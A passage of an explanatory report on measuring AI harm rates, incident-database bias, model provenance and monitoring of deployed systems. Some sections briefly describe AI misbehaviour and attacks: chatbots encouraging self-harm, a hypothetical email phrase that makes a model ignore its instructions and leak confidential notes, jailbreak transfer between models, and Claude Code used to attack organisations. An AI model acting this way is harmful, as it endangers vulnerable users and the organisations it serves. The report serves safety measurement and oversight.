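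But the counts depend on how likely an incident is to be recorded as well as how often harm occurs. Suppose a famous chatbot harms 1,000 people, and a group of obscure products together also harms 1,000. At the two pass rates calculated above, the database would contain about 531 cases for the chatbot and 16 for the obscure products. A count can also rise without any additional harm. If users learn to recognise a chatbot's mistakes, so that 90% of cases pass the attribution filter instead of 60%, the count rises by half.

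More people may also be using the product, and none of these counts adjusts for that. Whether incidents appear to be rising or falling can even depend on the baseline. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

Some incidents recorded under a well-known developer's name may involve another company's product. If a child had come to harm after talking to Kumma, the AIID's rules would let editors list OpenAI, which supplied the model, as the developer and FoloToy as the deployer. The case would then raise OpenAI's count even if the main mistake was FoloToy's. Allmendinger and colleagues would class OpenAI as an upstream provider and leave it out of their main analysis. If the bear had contained an open-weight model that nobody could identify, the case would not have counted against any model developer.

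Atherton and McGregor add some less obvious causes of high incident counts. A company with many products has more opportunities to appear in the database. Editors sometimes merge two records for the same company or label old incidents more thoroughly, and the company's total can then jump without any new incidents. They advise against using counts to compare safety unless researchers know how much people use each system and account for the bias in coverage.

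Little-known products can also be missing from the database entirely. If each incident had a 1.6% chance of being recorded, a product that had harmed 40 people in separate incidents would still have a 53% chance of not appearing.

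## How can harm rates be estimated when use is not counted?

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that someone records the harm

If the number of reported AI incidents doubles, the cause could be more use, more harm per use, or more reporting of the harm that occurs. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical review, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats these figures as a sign that safety work is falling further behind deployment. That may be right, but the count could also have risen this much if use had tripled while AI became somewhat safer per use, or if journalists had become more interested and reported more incidents.

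California offers a rare chance to check a news-based count, because companies testing driverless cars there must report their collisions and annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late news coverage hardly improved the correlation. The AIID figures also included Teslas with human drivers and some cars outside California, so the two series would not have matched exactly even if the press had covered every crash.

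The number of incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024. The number per million miles seemed to fall, though this could have been due to chance. Someone with only the incident count would have missed this apparent fall.

### A method for imperfect data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that uses public data to separate harm from use. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers often don't know how many people have encountered a disease.

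The analyst starts by writing a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event to count, and over what period. For the talking bear, the question might be "Among conversations in which a child under six asks an AI toy about a household object, in how many per year does the toy give dangerous advice?" To write the question, the analyst must decide whether to count conversations, children or toys.

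The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The first tier is a figure taken directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. The second is an estimate that combines partial sources. The third is a plausible range suggested by experts. The fourth is no estimate, which applies if the experts can't agree or if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. Confidence in the final answer is only as high as confidence in its weakest estimate. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true number of cases can't be lower than the recorded number.

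Constant errors matter less in a comparison between two periods. If a database catches 1% of cases in both years, its counts are 100 times too low but still show the correct trend. But if it catches 1% in the first year and 2% in the second, harm will appear to double even if it hasn't changed.

The two trends together determine the outcome.

| Outcome | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
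| Escalating | rising | rising |
| Mitigating | rising | falling |
| Concentrating | falling | rising |
| Receding | falling | falling |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the outcome is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of change, so total harm can grow quickly in a case classed as mitigating.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case covers conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to estimate how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them. No authoritative source had the answer, so they combined partial sources.

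They began with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. At one conversation per affected user, that gives

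34 million × 0.15% ≈ 51,000 conversations a week at the start, and

243 million × 0.15% ≈ 365,000 a week at the end.

Over the full years, exposure comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give an estimate of about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

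Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to

1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

of its former level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its answer is about right.) On these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total in 2025 because many more people confided in them, although the average conversation was safer.

The method also estimates how uncertain this conclusion is. Mengesha and colleagues judged that their harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. A program draws random sets of values within roughly those margins and classifies each set. Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% as a penalty for disagreement, then divides the remaining 68% between the two outcomes in proportion to their shares of the draws.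 The resulting weights are 58.6% mitigating (falling), 9.8% escalating (rising) and 31.6% unclassifiable.

The margins are guesses, so they don't justify this many decimals. The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If they overestimated the number of users by the same proportion in both years, neither trend would change. The apparent improvement depends almost entirely on the drop from 60% to 8%.

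OpenAI warns that those test results come from deliberately difficult conversations and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The direction of the change is more believable, since OpenAI also estimated that its safety changes reduced unsatisfactory responses about self-harm by 65%.

Annual totals can also hide a reversal. Harm rose from one year to the next, but on the same assumptions, the number of harmful conversations per month would have fallen from roughly 650,000 in July 2025 to little more than 100,000 in October.

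### Why ChatGPT's figures may not fit small products

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot because they had no equivalent data. This is reasonable for estimating the national total, since ChatGPT had most of the users, but much less reliable for small products. A companion app with a few million visits could be several times more dangerous than ChatGPT without noticeably changing the total.

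In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in three kinds of health crisis. Paediatricians who didn't know which chatbot they were rating judged 83.3% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, but only 22.2% of those from companion apps. The median general assistant had about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the median companion app. The researchers held only one conversation per crisis with each chatbot, so the results are more reliable for the two groups than for any one app.

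The same model can behave differently in another company's product than in its developer's own app. Toymakers and app companies usually reach a model through its API, which lets their software send it requests directly. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each through both the API and the developers' own apps. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% in the apps.

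Cantor and colleagues added no safety instructions to the API requests. If a product's maker does add them, its failure rate would probably fall between the two rates. Still, ChatGPT's figures would probably underestimate how often the talking bear fails.

Mengesha and colleagues work through five cases in full but could classify only two. One is driverless cars, where reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate of reported crashes therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The data were unusually good because companies must report crashes and the industry publishes mileage figures.

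For many small tools, even a rough measure of use is hard to find. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate the use of deepfake software from the GitHub stars of eight popular projects, giving older stars less weight. Stars don't show how many fake videos people made with each project.

### An invented example of a rare failure

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that chatbots give a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that n test conversations contain no such answer is

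(1 − 1/100,000)^n

which is 99% for 1,000 conversations. A tester would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety specialists call the "rule of 3". If n trials produce no harmful events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, a company can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit 300 times the true rate in the example.

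Now suppose people have two billion such conversations a month, either with one product or spread evenly across 10,000 products. Suppose also that 0.5% of failures reach a public database.

| | One product | 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per product each month | 2 billion | 200,000 |
| Total failures each month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures per product each month | 20,000 | 2 |
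| Total database entries each month | 100 | 100 |
| Average time between entries for one product | about 7 hours | more than 8 years |

The public suffers the same harm in both cases. The operator of the single product has 20,000 examples a month to learn from, while each small operator has about two. Even if the small operators noticed every failure, about one in seven would see none in a given month, and another one in seven would see four or more by chance. An operator who saw four could not tell whether the product had become more dangerous.

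A somewhat larger product, with two million conversations and 20 failures a month, would appear in the database about once every ten months. A regulator could easily mistake that entry for an isolated accident.

A reporting rate of 0.5% matches the FDA's estimate for medical devices, as given in *The Need for Greater Reporting of Medical Device Incidents* (2019). For drug reactions, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate of 5% to 10%, and says that the rate may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions. Even severe reactions can go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction.

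### Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

Some companies can avoid running hundreds of thousands of tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) covers fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the insurer's model. In the paper's main example, fine-tuning had made a security mistake in computer code rarer. Two thousand runs typically found no instances of the mistake, which was not enough to estimate its rate.

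They compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. Then they exaggerated the difference in the opposite direction until the mistake became common. One batch of 1,024 outputs contained 124 mistakes. They used these to work out how quickly the failure rate changed as they exaggerated the difference, and extrapolated back to the real model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct testing.

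The insurer has both versions of its model, so it has the access this method requires. But the method relies on fine-tuning that suppressed the failure, whereas the insurer fine-tuned its model to write letters. The insurer would also have to know which failure to look for.

Two other approaches relax some of these requirements. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a given bad response. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with failures nobody has thought of. After each test, its method updates an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain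 a new kind of failure. Testers can stop once this limit is low enough.

All three methods need someone to run tests. A toymaker that never tests long conversations will not benefit from better statistics.

### What pooling reports would repair

Small aircraft operators have a similar problem with rare events. NBAA's *Safety Data Sharing*, a page from the US business-aviation association, says many operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks. In the United States they can join ASIAS, a programme that pools safety data from airlines and other operators. According to ASIAS, the programme removes identifying details such as names and combines written safety reports with flight-recorder data. A representative of MITRE, the organisation that manages the database, told NBAA (2021) that the smallest operators gain the most. MITRE has an interest in attracting members, but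 pooling does add proportionally more data for operators that have little of their own.

In the invented example, an operator that sees two failures in 200,000 conversations can estimate its failure rate only roughly, with a standard 95% range from about one in 800,000 to one in 28,000. If 100 such operators pooled their data, they would have about 200 failures in 20 million conversations, narrowing the range to between one in 115,000 and one in 87,000. If the failure rate then doubled, the pool would contain about 400 failures the next month, far more than chance would plausibly explain.

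That calculation assumes the operators notice all their failures and also share the number of conversations. If they pooled only the failures users reported, they would still miss most of the harm and couldn't tell a rise in failures from a rise in use. A voluntary pool may attract the more careful companies, which would make its failure rate lower than the market's.

An accurate average can still hide a dangerous product. Suppose one of the 10,000 products failed in 1% of its conversations. It would cause 2,000 failures a month, 1,000 times as many as a typical product, but would raise the overall total by only a tenth. If the pool left out product names to encourage companies to take part, nobody could tell which product caused the extra failures.

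### What random sampling would repair

Auditors can estimate a harm rate by reading a random sample of conversations, because they know how many conversations are in the sample. They can also find harms that nobody has reported. Sampling requires access to records that operators usually keep private. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes working with operators as the most direct way to find out how often harm could have occurred.

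A small sample is enough to find failures when they are common. If a toy gives an unsuitable answer in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 conversations, or 30 from each of the 10,000 products, for the same chance. Estimating that rate to within about 20% would take 10 million conversations.

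Only software could screen about 10 million conversations, and it would raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, people would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find 100 real failures. OpenAI, which screens ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress, compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

### Harms that more data would still miss

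Neither approach works well for deliberate misuse. Fraudsters don't report their own attacks, and auditors can't sample the conversations of those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Victims may report an attack that succeeded, but few people report a scam they ignored, so the number of people exposed remains unknown.

Even the harm can be hard to measure. Mengesha and colleagues found that complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though criminals probably used it in many more. Older surveys suggest that fewer than one in 20 fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues suspected that attempts had grown faster than losses, which would mean people were getting better at recognising deepfake scams, but they judged the evidence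 too weak to classify the case.

Harms that develop slowly are also hard to count, because a single conversation may not reveal them. Jiao and colleagues discussed a 14-year-old's months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. An auditor who read one randomly chosen conversation from it might have found nothing wrong. Finding such cases requires following the same users over time or asking them about their experiences.

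Surveys can reveal far more reports of harm than incident databases do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The AI Incident Database had 12 entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm. However, a survey can't show what the chatbots wrote, and respondents may have understood "encouraged" differently.

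Like incident databases, pooled reports can hide a common cause if each product has a different name. This already happens with medical devices. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* warns that reports about a device's trade name may appear under different manufacturers. The aviation pool reduces the problem by letting its members look for hazards that affect a particular type of aircraft. The closest equivalent for AI would be to group failures by the underlying model. If 4,000 of the 10,000 products in the invented example used the same faulty model, each would have only a few failures, but together they would show a clear pattern. The people running the pool would need to know which model each product contained to see that pattern.

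## Can anyone tell which model is inside which product?

An operator can report which model failed only if it knows which model its product uses. A company that rents a closed model directly from the developer usually knows at least the model's name. If the company uses an open-weight model instead, it often has to rely on descriptions that strangers wrote voluntarily, which tend to get shorter and less reliable each time someone modifies the model.

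### From base model to customer letter

The insurer that fine-tuned its own model knows what it downloaded. A smaller insurer with no engineers might rent a letter-writing service instead. In this made-up case, a company releases a base model and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on legal documents. A second hobbyist merges the result with another model by averaging their parameters, and a third quantizes the merged model. A hosting company runs the compressed copy on its servers. A software firm pays for access to that copy and sells the letter-writing service to the insurer.

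The original release is usually the best documented. Developers on Hugging Face can describe a model's uses, training and limits on a page called a "model card". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models there and found that 67% had a card. Few developers seem to do anything to help people recognise their models later. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded text models and several image and video generators, and none of the reports mentioned techniques for tracing a model.

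The first hobbyist can name the parent model in a metadata field on the new model's page. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that this field is optional and unverified. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to filter out parents that were only generic names or local folders, and models that listed themselves as the parent.

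Other information gets lost at this stage. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually to a less restrictive one. A ban on certain uses can disappear this way, even if the parent's licence required everyone to pass it on.

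A merged model has at least two parent models, and its page may not show how much each contributed. Anyone who quantizes (compresses) it creates another file, often under a different account or on a different website. That file's page should name the compression method, since some methods weaken refusals more than others, but nobody enforces this.

The hosting company's customers can't see the file. They only send and receive text, and some resellers don't supply the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 reseller services and found that the answers from seven were statistically inconsistent with the model named, mostly in services that advertised premium Claude models. Another audit, cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), found mismatches in 46% of the services it checked. The audits used different tests, and neither figure may be typical of resellers. Even so, the software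 firm could name the wrong model without knowing it.

Application developers often drop information that they have a legal reason to keep. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) linked 28,516 applications on GitHub to the models they use. Common open licences require anyone who redistributes a model to include its copyright notice. When a model came with a complete notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Jewitt and colleagues could still identify the models because the applications' source code named them. The letter-writing service's code is private, so an outsider can't identify its model this way.

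By the time a letter reaches a customer, it may carry no sign that AI was involved.

### What the public record covers

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face. People added about 100,000 in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. Only 97,940 of the models, or about 3%, had more than 100 downloads, so tracing the ones that matter most is a much smaller job than tracing them all.

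More than 60% of models on the site document no parent, according to a study that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Some of these were trained from scratch, so the share of derivatives with an undocumented parent may be lower. Training data is even harder to trace. Jewitt and colleagues looked at about 152,000 models, nearly all of which had at least one "like" from a user. They could identify a training data set for only 26% of them, even when they counted data sets listed for a model's ancestors.

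There appears to be no overall figure for how many open models descend from a few bases, but partial figures suggest that a large share do. In 10a Labs' collection of models without safeguards, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families account for about 60% of the entries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models at least two modifications away from the original model receive only 7% of downloads. A regulator that tracked a few base models and their direct derivatives would therefore cover much of what people download, though not necessarily what they use, because one download can end up in a product with a million users.

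### Thirty well-known agents

Even large companies can document their commercial products poorly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, including ChatGPT Agent, browsers that carry out tasks by themselves and tools for automating office work. They searched public documents and asked the companies for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. For 25, the companies had disclosed no internal safety results. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a company has no safeguards or never tested its product, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. But customers and regulators can't rely on tests they don't know about. For 21 agents, the researchers also found no documentation that the product identifies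 itself as AI by default.

The index also gives a reason to concentrate on the frontier, since nearly all of the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Careful testing of these three families covers most of the models inside the agents, but not what the agents can do with their tools and permissions. Only four agents had agent-specific safety documentation.

Responsibility for these products is often divided. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build their own agents, automatically selects a model from OpenAI. The company that sets up an agent can't inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use their agents. The index covers only agents that are popular or come from major developers. Small products may well have even less documentation, since their makers have fewer staff to write it and fewer large customers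 to demand it.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable parts list for an AI system. The idea began in manufacturing and came to AI through ordinary software, where companies list the code libraries inside a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags as the main software formats and explains that they were not designed for models and data sets. SPDX and CycloneDX have since begun adding fields for AI.

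A useful entry for the small insurer's service would give the compressed model's exact version, supplier, licence and download location. It would name both parents of the merge and the data used for fine-tuning. It would also record known limitations and any safety assessment, and link to the bills for the parent models so that a reader could trace the model back to the original release.

The main official guidance is voluntary. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 (2026), led by Italy and Germany, published minimum elements for AI software bills of materials in May. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says the guidance describes what people can reasonably expect a bill of materials to contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the guidance with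 parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In the United States, a proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would forbid the Defense Department from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor supplies a bill of materials and can update it.

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of a bill of materials a computer could fill in from public information. They ran an automatic generator on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On the generator's 100-point scale, the average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

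| Information | Share of bills that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or related data sets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Even a score of 54 is generous, because twenty of the points are for basic items, such as the file's format and serial number, which every bill had. But the generator probably caused some of the gaps, since none of the bills recorded a model's intended use, although many model cards describe it. The study also had no field for the parent model, so a perfect score wouldn't show where a model came from.

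Making bills compulsory would give developers a reason to fill in the blanks, but they can only write down what they know. If the hosting company has secretly substituted a cheaper model, the software firm's bill will name the wrong model, even if it is complete and valid. If the second hobbyist never recorded what went into the merge, nobody further along can add it. Some newer tools create a signed bill automatically during training, which prevents later mistakes and alterations, but they can't document the millions of models that already exist.

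### Comparing parameters

When paperwork is missing, testing the model itself can sometimes identify it. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, identifies exact copies but changes completely if anyone alters a single parameter. Ancestry tests measure similarity instead. Developers start training from random numbers, so models trained separately by different companies have unrelated parameters even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays similar to the original.

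Suppose x is a long list of parameters from the parent and y the list from the same positions in the suspected child. A common measure of similarity is the cosine,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change that is r times as large as x and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine becomes

1 / √(1 + r²).

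This is 0.999 for a change one-twentieth the size of the original and 0.71, still far from zero, for a change as large as the original.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes this comparison on a sample of parameters, which takes about two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and doesn't require downloading the whole file. A 4-bit copy of the open-weight model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares three other properties, including how much the parameters vary from layer to layer, and combines the results into a probability.

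Merges can be taken apart in a similar way. If a merged model is a weighted average of its parents, then so is any sample of its parameters:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

The tool finds the weights that fit best. For one model whose maker had published the weights as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still didn't confidently classify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The tool also needs a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list produces misleading weights.

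In the main benchmark, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models tested and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. By the rule of 3, that result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8%. At that rate, checking one model against the tool's 37 reference models would produce about one false match on average. The true rate may be far lower, but Bin Adil and Aamir built both the tool and the benchmark, and they say they want a larger benchmark.

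Very heavy fine-tuning can weaken the similarity between a model's parameters and the original's. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), similarity scores based on parameters fell clearly for some extensively fine-tuned models, while scores from the paper's own method stayed close to 1. Adding layers can also prevent a match. Someone hiding a model's origin can rearrange its parameters so that they no longer line up with the original's, without changing the model's behaviour. Some similarity measures still work after this rearrangement, but researchers have published attacks that defeat fingerprints once thought robust. These methods cannot detect distillation, because a model trained to imitate another has its own parameters.

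A good test may also fail to settle a dispute over a model's origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between parameter patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before any neutral party could repeat it.

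### Comparing answers

None of these comparisons work on the letter-writing service, because an outsider can't read its parameters. Other tests need only the text that a model produces. *KBF* looks for numerical facts that a known model can only just recall, asks a service about them, and checks whether its answers match the model's as often as they should. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and never wrongly rejected the genuine model. But it tests whether the service is running that exact model, so a fine-tuned descendant might fail.

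*Stemma* (2026) tests whether one model was derived from another. The examiner needs full access to the original model but only has to exchange text with the suspected derivative. The method assumes that nobody has set up the suspected model to detect the test questions or alter its answers to them. A talking toy bear restricted to discussing animals might defeat the test unintentionally by refusing to answer the questions.

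*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) identifies a model by the order of its training data. Developers shuffle this data, and examples used late in training leave stronger traces in the model than those used early. An independently trained model's text should not match the late examples more closely than the early ones. If a suspect model's text consistently does, the suspect is probably the original model or a descendant. The examiner has to know the order, which few developers publish.

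A developer could instead add a hidden mark to a model before release. Casper and colleagues report that marks in a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or quantization, the changes a tracing method most needs to withstand.

### When a widely used base model has a flaw

Suppose researchers find that a certain phrase in an email makes the small insurer's base model ignore its instructions and copy confidential notes into its reply. They tell the original developer, which publishes a corrected version a month later.

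Hugging Face can put a warning on the model's page and contact everyone who declared a derivative. Some derivatives are made from other derivatives, so contacting only the makers of direct ones would not reach everyone. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, for example, only 18 of the 146 documented derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 came directly from the original, and warning only the makers of those 18 would miss the other 128.

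Parameter tests could find many of the undeclared derivatives. Casper and colleagues warn that mapping the ancestry of every model on such a site would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Finding the descendants of one faulty model is easier, because each candidate needs only one comparison. At two minutes per comparison, one computer could check the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in about 136 days, and 100 computers could do it in less than a day and a half. Larger models would take longer, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't yet unpack two common 4-bit formats.

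Private copies would still be missing. The original developer may have a list of people who registered to download the model, but the small insurer isn't on it. The warning would have to pass through the three hobbyists, the hosting company and the software firm. If each of these five passed it on with a probability of 80%, the insurer would hear about the flaw only

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

of the time.

| | Software vulnerability notice | Car recall | Flaw in an open-weight model |
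|---|---|---|---|
| How do people find affected copies? | they check their software against the versions listed | the manufacturer uses production and registration records | declared derivatives and parameter tests, but not for private copies |
| What is the remedy? | a new version of the faulty part | a repair or software update | a corrected model, which others must fine-tune and test again |
| Who has to act? | often nobody, unless a contract or sector rule requires it | the manufacturer | usually nobody |

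In ordinary software, a vulnerability notice doesn't usually force anyone to update, and many companies leave known flaws unfixed for months. But a company can search its own systems for the faulty version, which is the main advantage ordinary software has over AI. A bill of materials would make the same search possible for AI, but only if somebody also published notices in a form that software could match against it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 agencies called a bill of materials on its own "not sufficient" and recommended that companies connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

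In a car recall, the law can hold the manufacturer responsible. The closest equivalent here would be the software firm, if a regulator had power over its product. The model's original developer can only publish a correction and hope that others adopt it.

### Do related models fail alike?

The case for tracing is strongest if a flaw in a base model usually persists in models derived from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that shared base models can cause failures in many products at the same time, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, and there seems to be little direct evidence about it.

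The limited evidence is mixed on how useful it is to know which model a product is built on. Han and Takahashi's patch for Llama derivatives suggests that a single fix can help related models. But the derivatives they tested varied widely in safety, and even compressed copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse requests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (cited by Casper and colleagues) found that the similarity of two models helps predict whether a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one will also work on the other, although models can be similar without sharing an ancestor.

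A notice about the email phrase should therefore tell people that their model may be affected and how to check. Checking for a known flaw takes little effort. The small insurer could send its letter-writing service a few emails containing the phrase, without knowing anything about the model's ancestry. But an attacker could do the same once the phrase is public. Researchers often keep the details of a flaw in ordinary software private until most users have had time to update, but some copies of an open-weight model will never be updated, so there may be no safe date for publishing the phrase.

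## Who can observe a system in use when its developer cannot?

Identifying the model inside a product doesn't show what the product does in use. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through those servers, so the developer can keep logs, look for abuse and close accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations at once. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each target might have noticed its own attack, but no developer would have seen all 30.

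Developers also study their logs to learn what people use AI for. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares such studies and reports that computer and mathematical work made up 36% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai but 6.5% on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The studies covered different periods and sorted conversations differently, which explains some of the gap. Even so, one company's logs are a poor guide to how people use another company's product, and probably a worse one to how they use a model on a private server.

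Even a developer that runs its own model sees only part of how it is used. Attackers who broke into Mexican government and water-utility systems combined OpenAI's models with Claude, so neither company's logs would have recorded the whole operation. Business customers also stand between the developer and the user, as the toymaker Alilo did with its talking bunny.

The developer of an open-weight model loses the usage logs and the ability to cut off an abuser. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that developers can no longer ensure that AI-generated pictures carry a label, because users can remove the labelling software. Other companies can observe some of the use that the developer cannot. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to models from nearly every provider, including open-weight models, and found that programming made up 58% of the text it handled. A company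 that only rents out computers can normally see that a machine is busy, but not what the model on it is writing.

### No agreed way to monitor

Companies with full access to their systems are still working out how to monitor them. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers.

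Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Participants were often unsure what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and what to do when a tool raised an alarm. They also discussed how people interact with AI more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected these interactions.

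A developer often learns how customers use its model only if a deployer tells it, and privacy law or a contract may stop the deployer from sharing its logs. Some employers also don't know which AI services their staff use, because people use them through personal accounts and devices.

In the US government's main survey of the field, Rao and colleagues cover only AI systems and the components that interact directly with them. They leave out how models spread, and say their findings have "a particular relevance" to frontier generative systems. The survey therefore does not address the most basic questions about small, widely deployed systems, such as how many copies of a model are running and where. Researchers who want to answer these questions have to use the traces that AI systems leave in public.

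### Counting the tools that agents use

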